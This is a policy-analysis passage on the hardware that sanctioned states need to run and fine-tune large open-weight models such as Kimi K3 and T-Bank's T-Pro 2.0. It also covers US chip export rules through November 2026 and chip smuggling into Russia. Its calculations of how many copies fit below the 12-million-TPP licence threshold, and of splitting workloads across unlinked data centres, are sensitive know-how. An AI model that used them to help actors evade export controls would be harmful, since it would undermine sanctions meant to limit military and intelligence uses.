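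Desktop machines with shared memory need fewer parts. Apple's M3 Ultra reads its memory at 819 GB a second, according to figures Willison quotes, and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer with 128 GB of memory, at 273 GB a second. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) put the price of a Mac cluster with 1.5 terabytes of memory at just under $40,000.

MindStudio describes four Mac Studios with 2 terabytes of memory in total running an 817 GB version of K3. They generated 14.7 tokens a second and processed prompts at 238 tokens a second. vcruz305 ran the 330 GB version on three Sparks at about 6.5 tokens a second, with room for only about 8,000 tokens of text. In the Nvidia forum thread *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, a user reports running the uncompressed model at home on sixteen machines built around the Spark's chip.

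The links between machines limit how far these clusters can grow. Like the chips in a server, the machines have to exchange results in every layer. Each exchange carries little data, but the delays add up. If each of K3's 93 layers needs one exchange and each exchange takes a millisecond, the cluster cannot write more than 11 tokens a second, however fast its memory is. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that linked Macs ran Kimi K2 at 5 tokens a second over a standard connection and at 25 with remote direct memory access, which bypasses most of the usual network processing.

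That speed requires direct cables. MindStudio's four Macs used six cables, one for each pair of machines. Eight Macs would need 28 cables and seven ports on each machine, but an M3 Ultra Mac Studio has only six. Sparks can use network switches, but the network is easy to misconfigure. In *Two multi-node DGX Spark wins*, a user found that the software had switched to a 2 GB-a-second connection without any error message.

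### What this hardware can do in a day

The ministry with 10 million documents a day needs about 62 modern accelerators to produce 200 tokens of output for each. The K3 machine with 768 GB of DDR5 reads 50 to 70 tokens a second. It would take about 80 seconds to process each 2,000-token document and would finish about 1,000 a day. The cluster of four Macs would process about 3,900 a day, so the ministry would need some 2,500 such clusters.

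Wang and colleagues' server does better with the smaller DeepSeek-R1. It could process about 12,000 documents a day if the software combines them into long prompts. The ministry would still need about 800 of these servers, with 1,600 gaming cards in total.

A few analysts could work with such a machine, especially if it ran a K2-class model at around 20 tokens a second. K3 at 6 tokens a second would be frustratingly slow, since 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer would take nearly three minutes. The machine could also realistically process a batch of a few hundred to a few thousand documents overnight. Running a fleet of coding agents is not realistic, because the four Macs would need ten minutes to process a typical agent request of 142,000 tokens from scratch. KTransformers can also fine-tune very large models on mixed hardware, but fine-tuning requires a lot of arithmetic, which this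 hardware does too slowly.

Servers, memory modules and gaming cards are easier to get than accelerators because far more of them are in circulation, many second-hand. Supplying them to Russia, Iran or North Korea is still mostly unlawful, because the sanctions on those countries cover much ordinary computing equipment as well as advanced chips.

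## T-Pro: the hardware needed to fine-tune an open model in Russia

T-Bank, a large Russian bank formerly called Tinkoff, downloads open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, trains them further on Russian text and publishes the resulting models. Its T-Pro 2.0 shows what it takes to adapt an open model in a sanctioned country, because the bank has disclosed most of the training process and some of the hardware. Two of the main training stages took a total of 37 hours on 32 Nvidia H100s. SGLang lists the same number of H100s for running a single copy of Kimi K3.

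### How T-Bank adapted Qwen

In December 2024 T-Bank released version 1.0 of its T-lite and T-Pro models, both based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. T-Bank (2024) asked why anyone should build expensive models when they could adapt the best on the market. T-lite has 7.6 billion parameters. According to *T-lite-it-1.0*, a summary of the model by the hosting company Featherless, T-Bank trained it on another 140 billion tokens before fine-tuning it to follow instructions.

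T-Pro 2.0 followed in July 2025. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper by T-Bank's Gen-T team, describes the model's training. The base model, Qwen3-32B, is dense, meaning it uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token.

| Stage | Data | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 40 billion tokens of questions and answers | Not disclosed |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 500,000 examples, each used twice | 32 H100s for 9 hours |
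| Preference tuning | 100,000 pairs of answers | 32 H100s for 28 hours |
| Draft model for speculative decoding | Not disclosed | 8 H100s, time not disclosed |

Most of the model's shift towards Russian came from midtraining. About 49 per cent of the tokens were Russian and 36 per cent English. Reasoning problems were the largest category of data. Supervised fine-tuning then trained the model to imitate a smaller set of carefully chosen answers. For preference tuning, the model generated 16 answers to each instruction, a separate scoring model picked the best and the worst, and training made answers like the best one more likely.

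T-Bank also changed how the model divides text into tokens. Qwen3 splits Russian words into many small pieces, so the team replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in the model's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones. This cut the average number of tokens per Russian word by 24 per cent on Wikipedia text, from 3.12 to 2.38, and by 16 per cent on the team's own fine-tuning data. Because the computation required rises with the number of tokens, a ministry would need correspondingly fewer chips to process the same Russian documents.

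Much of the training data came from larger Chinese models. Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, rewrote the answers in the midtraining data. For most of the fine-tuning set, Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3 wrote eight candidate answers to each of 468,000 prompts, about 3.7 million in all, and the scoring model selected among them. Adapting a model this way therefore requires running a stronger one at high volume. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3-235B's weights take 470 GB of memory, which fits on one server with eight H100s.

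### What the training improved

The Gen-T team compared T-Pro 2.0 with its base model and with GigaChat 2 Max, an earlier model from Sber, Russia's largest bank. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | GigaChat 2 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERA (general Russian ability) | 66.0 | 58.2 | 67.0 |
| ruMMLU-Pro (knowledge, in Russian) | 69.7 | 67.7 | 64.9 |
| Arena Hard Ru (dialogue) | 91.1 | 84.0 | 61.4 |
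| WildChat Hard Ru (dialogue) | 72.6 | 59.6 | 10.1 |
| T-Math (Russian olympiad problems) | 54.1 | 52.9 | 14.2 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, in English) | 76.5 | 80.8 | 11.0 |

The extra training clearly improved Russian conversation but hardly changed mathematical ability, which T-Pro inherited from Qwen. The English mathematics score fell slightly. T-Pro's large lead over GigaChat 2 Max in mathematics probably comes from reasoning at length before answering, since OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly as GigaChat does, scored only 10.6 on T-Math.

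The dialogue gains may be somewhat inflated. DeepSeek-V3.1 graded both dialogue tests, and T-Bank had trained T-Pro partly on answers from DeepSeek-V3, so the grader may have given higher scores to a familiar style. The team did not train T-Pro specifically for tool use, and expects it to perform no better than Qwen3-32B as an agent.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in the model. With Adam, the standard optimizer (the procedure that decides how far to move each parameter), the usual arrangement takes 16 bytes per parameter:

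- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which gives the direction of the next correction
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny corrections don't disappear in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of earlier gradients

That is eight times what the weights alone take at 16 bits. The figures below leave out working memory for intermediate results.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for full fine-tuning | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
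|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-lite 1.0 | 7.6 billion | 122 GB | 2 | 1 |
| T-Pro 2.0 | 32 billion | 512 GB | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 3.8 TB | 47 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 44.8 TB | 560 | 156 |

A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so it can hold the 512 GB needed for T-Pro 2.0 with 16 GB per chip to spare. That is tight, because T-Bank trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and long texts produce a lot of intermediate results. Spreading the 512 GB across 32 chips would leave 64 GB free on each. T-Bank also saved memory by discarding most intermediate results and recomputing them when needed.

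Quantization helps much less with full fine-tuning than with running a model. Although Kimi K3's expert weights are 4-bit, full fine-tuning normally needs more precise copies of them, along with gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A state could run K3 on one server with eight 288 GB chips and still need twenty such servers to fine-tune all of its weights.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a frozen matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and the adapted model uses:

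W + B × A

If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26 million numbers. B could have 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they contain about 164,000 numbers, or 0.6 per cent as many as W, but their product has the same shape as W and can adjust all of it. The shared dimension, here 16, is called the rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more memory.

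Only the added numbers need gradients and running averages. Suppose they come to 0.5 per cent of a 32-billion-parameter model, or 160 million:

frozen weights: 32 billion × 2 bytes = 64 GB

trained weights: 160 million × 16 bytes ≈ 2.6 GB

LoRA reduces the total from 512 GB to about 67 GB, which fits on one H100. Storing the frozen weights at 4 bits reduces it to less than 20 GB, which fits within the 32 GB of an RTX 5090 gaming card. For Kimi K3, the same share would add about 224 GB to the 1.56-terabyte download. The total of 1.8 terabytes would fit on one server with eight 288 GB chips, although working memory could limit the length of the training texts. LoRA therefore reduces the minimum for adapting K3 from 156 chips to about eight, the same number needed to run it.

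LoRA saves much less computing time than memory. Training still runs each token through the whole frozen model and propagates the error back through it. LoRA skips only the calculation of gradients for the frozen weights, which is about a third of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

A small addition can teach a model a house style, a document format or a narrow task, but it generally absorbs less from a very large amount of new material. T-Bank's new vocabulary required a broad change. The Gen-T team found that the model needed about 4 billion tokens to make most of the adjustment, more than its later fine-tuning stage alone could have supplied.

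### How long the training takes

A common rule gives the arithmetic for full training:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations go into processing the token, and four into working out the corrections. For T-Pro's midtraining:

6 × 32 billion × 40 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ operations

At 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Midtraining would then take about 5,300 chip-hours, which is a week on 32 H100s or four weeks on one server with eight. Recomputing intermediate results and handling long texts add to the work, so the real run on 32 chips could have taken closer to two weeks.

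The disclosed fine-tuning time suggests this estimate is reasonable. At the same speed, 32 H100s would process about 2.2 billion tokens in nine hours. Over two passes through 500,000 examples, that is 2,200 tokens per example, a plausible length for a set that includes worked solutions and long documents.

Generating the training data adds substantially to the compute needed. If Qwen3-235B wrote half of the 40 billion midtraining tokens at 2,000 tokens a second per chip, it needed another 2,800 chip-hours. Rejected answers and failed experiments used additional chip-hours.

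For a mixture-of-experts model, memory is a much bigger obstacle than computing time. Training Kimi K3 on the same 40 billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²² operations, only three times as many as T-Pro required, because K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. Eight B300-class chips running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak could perform those operations in about five weeks, but they have only a twentieth of the memory full fine-tuning needs.

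### The claimed saving of up to 90 per cent

A T-Bank representative told ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, that building version 1.0 of T-lite and T-Pro on existing models cost 80 to 90 per cent less than training from scratch. T-Bank has not published the calculation behind this figure.

The saving is much larger when measured in computing alone. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, 900 times as many as T-Bank used in midtraining. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 4.8 million H100-hours, or 17 years on T-Bank's 32 chips.

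The financial saving is probably smaller because the final training runs account for little of the cost. T-Pro 2.0's estimated midtraining and two disclosed stages add up to about 6,500 chip-hours, which would have cost about $13,000 at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for an H100. The paper lists 15 contributors, whose salaries presumably cost far more. A company training from scratch would also have to pay for staff, data and experiments, so a saving of 80 to 90 per cent is believable.

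### GigaChat, Cotype and Yandex's models

Sber trains its GigaChat models from scratch. GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters, of which about 41 billion are active, according to *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. Sber published the weights on 26 November 2026.

GigaChat 4 is close in design to DeepSeek-V3, which is only slightly smaller and also has 256 experts per layer. It also uses DeepSeek's method for picking out the relevant parts of long texts. The model card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, a predecessor, refers users to DeepSeek-V3's guides for help running it. Sber needs to do less research because it uses a published design, but it still has to train all the weights itself.

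According to Antipov, Sber raised its target for the first stage of training from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. If it reached the target, the same rule gives:

6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 3.4 million H100-hours, or about 1,400 H100s running for 100 days. Large mixture-of-experts models often train less efficiently, which would raise the number, while 8-bit arithmetic would lower it. Either way, GigaChat 4 took several hundred times as much compute as T-Pro 2.0. Before the release, experts cited in Ведомости's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) estimated the development cost at 4 to 6 billion rubles.

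The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that Russian companies can fine-tune models on small clusters but cannot train them from scratch. GigaChat 4 is strong evidence that at least Sber can train a model from scratch. The paper also repeats reports that Sber's models build on Chinese ones, but Sber has published intermediate versions from GigaChat 4's training, so outsiders have a way to check that the company trained it.

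GigaChat 4, which Sber trained from scratch, was not clearly better than DeepSeek 4.1, which Sber could have downloaded. In Sber's own tests, GigaChat 4 scored 71 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 62 for DeepSeek 4.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GigaChat 4 scored 24 per cent, compared with 43 for DeepSeek 4.1.

Other large Russian companies start from Qwen. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) summarizes tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, which found that Cotype, from the mobile operator MTS, is based on Qwen-2.5-32B. Of the five Russian models tested, all but GigaChat were built on Qwen. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, acknowledges that its Alice AI model started from Qwen3-235B and says this cut training time about tenfold.

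Russian law allows both approaches. An act that parliament passed in July 2026 requires a "sovereign" model to come entirely from a Russian company but lets a "national" one include foreign open-source components.

### Why 32 billion parameters?

T-Pro 2.0 and Cotype are both built on base models with 32 billion parameters. Their developers may have chosen this size because they lacked chips, wanted to save money, or judged that models of this size are good enough.

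T-Bank's 32 H100s could have handled a somewhat larger model. They have 2,560 GB of memory, enough to fully fine-tune a model of perhaps 100 billion parameters with memory to spare. But Alibaba's Qwen3 family had no model between 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning of the larger one takes at least 47 H100s, so a chip shortage could have ruled it out if T-Bank could spare only 32. The paper gives the number of chips the bank used but not the number it owned. Yandex's choice of the 235-billion-parameter model shows that at least one Russian company could work with a larger model.

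The dates also suggest that a shortage of servers was not the main reason T-Bank adapted Qwen. The bank settled on this approach in 2024, when intermediaries were still bringing thousands of AI servers a year into Russia, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe figures reported by bne IntelliNews. By 2026 the number had dropped to dozens.

The evidence for cost is more direct. It includes T-Bank's own explanation in 2024 and the price of running the model. T-Pro 2.0 fits on one H100, while a 235-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs most of an eight-chip server. T-Bank's public demonstration of T-Pro 2.0 serves about 20 people at a time on one H100. T-Bank has kept to small models since. Its search model *T-Search* starts from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. CNews' *Группа «Т-Технологии» представила открытые ИИ-модели нового класса T-Decision-1* (2026)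 describes five models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters that choose from a list of options instead of writing an answer, for jobs such as directing customer enquiries. The company says they reduce running costs by a factor of two to five at similar quality.

A cheap model saves money only if it can do the work required. T-Pro 2.0 scored nearly as well as GPT-4o on the Russian knowledge test, so it is probably good enough for customer service and office work. It would be a weaker choice for difficult research or long programming tasks.

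Chip controls can also raise costs without making chips unobtainable. T-Bank might have chosen a larger base model if H100s had been as cheap in Moscow as in London. In July 2026, Sber announced that GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was nearly half the size of its predecessor and needed less hardware (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). Less than five months later, Sber returned to more than 700 billion parameters. The available evidence best supports cost and sufficient quality as T-Bank's reasons for its choice. The price of scarce chips was probably part of that cost, but its share has not been measured.

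## The United States chip rules up to November 2026

US export rules restrict the chips that run large models but not published weights. T-Bank could download Qwen without breaking these rules, but a company would break the law by shipping the bank 32 H100s without a licence. Since November 2026 the rules have also covered large blocks of chips that companies from arms-embargoed countries rent abroad.

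### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which accelerators need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

"Dense" leaves out the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. An H100 performs 989 trillion dense operations a second at 16 bits:

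989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16 bits, but the bit length is half as large, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for restricted destinations, as do some slower chips with high performance for their area. The rules do not cover most gaming cards, but they do cover the RTX 5090, which has a TPP of about 6,700. Ordinary processors and server memory are not accelerators, so these rules do not cover them.

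TPP is a better guide to training than to inference because it doesn't measure memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's. But the H20 reads its memory at 4,000 GB a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, so it can generate text faster for a single user. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 too.

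### Which countries and which chips

Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Cuba. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the chip rules name Macau separately. The rules also apply to companies elsewhere if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as its parent does.

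Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so US export law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made chip if the chip comes directly from US technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the rule covers nearly all advanced accelerators. BIS has warned that it may also cover Huawei's Ascend chips.

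The rule originally applied only when a chip was going to certain destinations. BIS extended it worldwide in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule keeps that scope.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first chip rule, in October 2022, restricted exports to China of accelerators that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept most of the arithmetic speed. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test for link speed, which brought both chips under control, and required licences for exports to more than 40 other countries to make diversion harder. BIS described the two rules as limiting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own.

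In December 2024 BIS introduced new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and on more foreign-made items, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A Chinese company that designs its own accelerator still needs HBM for it.

The Biden administration published its broadest chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Industry and several US allies objected, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

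### The January 2026 terms for the H200

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send advanced accelerators to China under a "presumption of denial", which meant it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200 and B300 do not.

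An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before they leave.

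The exporter must also list any remote users that are located in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places, or that have a parent company there. This could show BIS whether, for example, a Chinese data centre plans to serve Russian customers.

The first condition ties deliveries to China to deliveries in the United States. For every 32 H200s that Nvidia delivers to US customers, it could send 16 to China, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3. A copy would need fewer MI325Xs, which have 256 GB of memory each. A server with eight of them has 2,048 GB in total and could in principle hold K3.

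The easier terms cover only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. BIS might therefore approve an H200 for a company in Shanghai but would normally refuse the same chip for that company's data centre in Malaysia.

### Why published weights were never covered

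Of these rules, only the AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) limited the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It covered a closed model only if training had used at least 10²⁶ operations, about 20 times the estimated training compute of GigaChat 4. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one.

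The exemption follows the general principle that US export law does not cover most publicly available software and technology. It is also practical, since nobody can recall published files.

The November 2026 rule also abolished the category for closed weights, as Morrison Foerster points out. The government still has other ways to restrict closed models, such as the directive it sent Anthropic in June. But a state that wants to host Kimi K3 can legally get the weights from Moonshot and the software to run them from vLLM or SGLang. The chip rules affect only the hardware it needs.

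### Is hardware the right thing to control?

Supporters of the controls point out that accelerators, unlike files, are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make. Using a model more takes more chips, so a limit on chips also limits how much a state can do with weights it already has. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, says Chinese technology founders have named computing power, not money or engineers, as the main constraint on their progress. It also quotes an estimate that American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

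Critics reply that restricted chips still get through and that the controls can harm the United States. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. It supports some restrictions but argues that badly designed ones damage US interests. Nvidia has long argued that a ban gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei.

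Chip export controls are much more effective against training and high-volume inference than against loading a single copy of a model. A company training a leading model needs tens of thousands of accelerators in one place for months, and that many are hard to hide or smuggle. An office that wants one copy of Kimi K3 needs between eight and 32 accelerators, and no border control can reliably stop shipments that small.

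### The November 2026 rule

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. BIS repeated that position in 2014.

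The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for a BIS regulation. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

The first part of the rule concerns data centres that serve customers from D:5 countries or Macau. BIS requires a licence for supplying the chips, not for renting out their computing power. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides such customers with more than 12 million TPP in total. In US export law, knowing includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement simply by not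 asking.

A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on these customers after receiving its chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), operators that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The bureau will decide each application on its merits. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop.

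The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply. A server assembled in Malaysia from parts made in several countries still comes under the rule if it contains a covered American chip.

The second part adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is under a US arms embargo, but BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that this exemption depends on monthly reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

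A third part concerns chip factories, which already had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip without evidence otherwise. The rule now gives designers in countries subject to licence requirements fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This makes it harder, for example, for a Chinese company to order its own accelerators through a firm in Singapore.

### How much fits under 12 million TPP

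The threshold comes to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

Nvidia rates the B300 at up to 15,000 trillion dense operations a second at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 60,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

Some versions of the B300 are about a tenth slower, which would raise the number to about 220. The memory requirements for Kimi K3 then determine how many copies fit below the threshold:

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the threshold | Chips for one copy of K3 | Copies of K3 |
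|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 | 32 | 23 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 16 | 47 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 8 | 25 |

The H200 allows twice as many copies as the H100 because it has the same TPP but much more memory. A customer who only wants to run models can therefore run more copies within the threshold by choosing chips with a lot of memory relative to their arithmetic speed.

The next table compares the threshold with some larger jobs. Apart from T-Bank's H100s, it counts all chips as B300s.

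| Job | Chips | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning T-Pro 2.0 | 32 | 0.5 million | 4% |
| K3 reading 10 million documents a day, with 200 tokens of output each | 62 | 3.7 million | 31% |
| The same, with 1,000 tokens of output each | 109 | 6.5 million | 55% |
| Full fine-tuning of K3 | 156 | 9.4 million | 78% |
| 1,000 coding agents using K3 | 1,000 | 60 million | 500% |
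| A training run on 10,000 chips | 10,000 | 600 million | 5,000% |

The ministry with 10 million documents a day could rent all the chips it needs and stay well below the threshold. At vLLM's best reported rate of about 2,000 tokens a second per chip, 200 B300s would produce about 35 billion tokens a day, or 35,000 for each of a million civil servants. The real output would probably be lower because the rate may include input tokens. A large fleet of coding agents, however, would need a licence.

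BIS intends the rule mainly to stop companies from embargoed countries using American chips to train advanced models. The threshold rules out the largest training runs, but smaller ones stay below it. If the earlier estimate of 3.4 million H100-hours is right, a developer with 758 H100s could train a model like GigaChat 4 from scratch in about six months.

The threshold applies to each data centre, or to each group of linked ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could apparently rent up to 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected data centres. This would help little with training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results. But separate copies of K3 don't need to communicate, so splitting them among five data centres would slow them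 only slightly. BIS might still treat the sites as linked if the customer's own software distributed requests among them. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, and the firm recommends that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that research firm's analysis, reports that Chinese laboratories may move training back to China and run inference overseas. That would make sense because inference is much easier than training to divide into blocks below the threshold.

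### Does the rule cover governments?

BIS's explanation of the rule does not make clear whether the rule covers government users. Its summary refers to "companies headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau, but a later passage describes the control as covering "an entity headquartered in" one of them. A ministry is an entity but not normally a company.

The purpose of the rule favours the broader reading. BIS wants to keep American computing power away from foreign military and intelligence work, and it would make little sense to restrict a Chinese online retailer but not the Chinese defence ministry. A cautious data centre operator would probably treat a ministry as covered. The rule covers a government that rents through a state-owned company or a contractor under either reading, because the supplier's customer is then a company. Below 12 million TPP, the rule does not require a licence for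 either kind of customer.

The ambiguity matters only for rented chips. Shipping accelerators directly to a D:5 country requires a licence because of the destination, whether the buyer is a ministry, a bank or a university.

### The separate sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea

A small rental or an ordinary server can still be illegal under other US laws. China is the main target of the chip rules, but most other computer trade with it remains legal. Russia, Iran and North Korea face broad sanctions that would remain even if BIS abolished its accelerator rules.

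Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States has required licences to export a wide range of electronics to Russia, including ordinary processors, memory and servers, and it normally refuses to grant them. The Treasury also prohibits dealings with many Russian banks and companies, which makes it harder to pay for goods that are still legal to export. European countries and Japan have similar restrictions.

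United States embargoes bar American companies from selling goods or services to Iran and North Korea, with narrow exceptions, so an American cloud company generally cannot rent accelerators to either government. United Nations sanctions also prohibit all member states from supplying North Korea with electrical equipment and machinery, a category that includes computers.

These differences matter most for the cheap machines that keep a model's experts in ordinary memory. An exporter can usually send a server with no accelerator to a civilian buyer in China without a licence, but not to one in Russia, Iran or North Korea.

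### Bills before Congress in December 2026

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out one remaining gap: Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This doesn't count as an export because the chips never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives according to Patel and colleagues, would give BIS explicit power to control remote access.

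Three other bills could become law as part of the annual defence bill. In July 2026, Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include all three:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match US controls on chipmaking equipment.
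- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter asking House leaders to keep the three provisions in the final text of the defence bill, which was still before Congress in early December.

A version of the Chip Security Act from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require location verification on advanced chips before export. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a short message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another device cannot answer in its place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

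maximum distance ≈ 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location, because an overloaded network can also delay replies from a chip that is where it should be.

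The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building such a mechanism into chips would give attackers a new way into the systems that use them. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could interfere with how a chip works. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether technical checks can replace enforcement by officials.

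The bill has no kill switch, which addresses part of the security objection but also limits what the bill could achieve. A smuggled chip that is disconnected from the internet would stop responding to location checks, and the exporter would learn that it was missing, but the chip would keep running downloaded model weights. Location checks could still help investigators find the companies that divert chips and stop their next shipment. They would not help with accelerators that left the United States before the requirement took effect, including any that sanctioned states already have.

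## Russia: chips bought through intermediaries and what they run

Nvidia stopped supplying Russia soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. US and European sanctions prohibit most sales of its products there, but Russian companies have kept buying them through intermediaries in other countries. Russia's cloud companies also sell access to open-weight models, and demand for these models grew several-fold in the first half of 2026. Russia can clearly load large models, but it is less clear how much a shortage of chips limits its use of them.

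### What Yle found in the customs records

On 5 December 2026 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle published an investigation based on customs records since the invasion of Ukraine. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports Yle's finding that more than 300 companies had sold Nvidia products worth at least $108 million to Russian buyers. Most of the goods were already under US or EU sanctions when they shipped, and some buyers supply the arms industry directly. NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026) adds that most of the sellers are registered in China. Others shipped from the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia.

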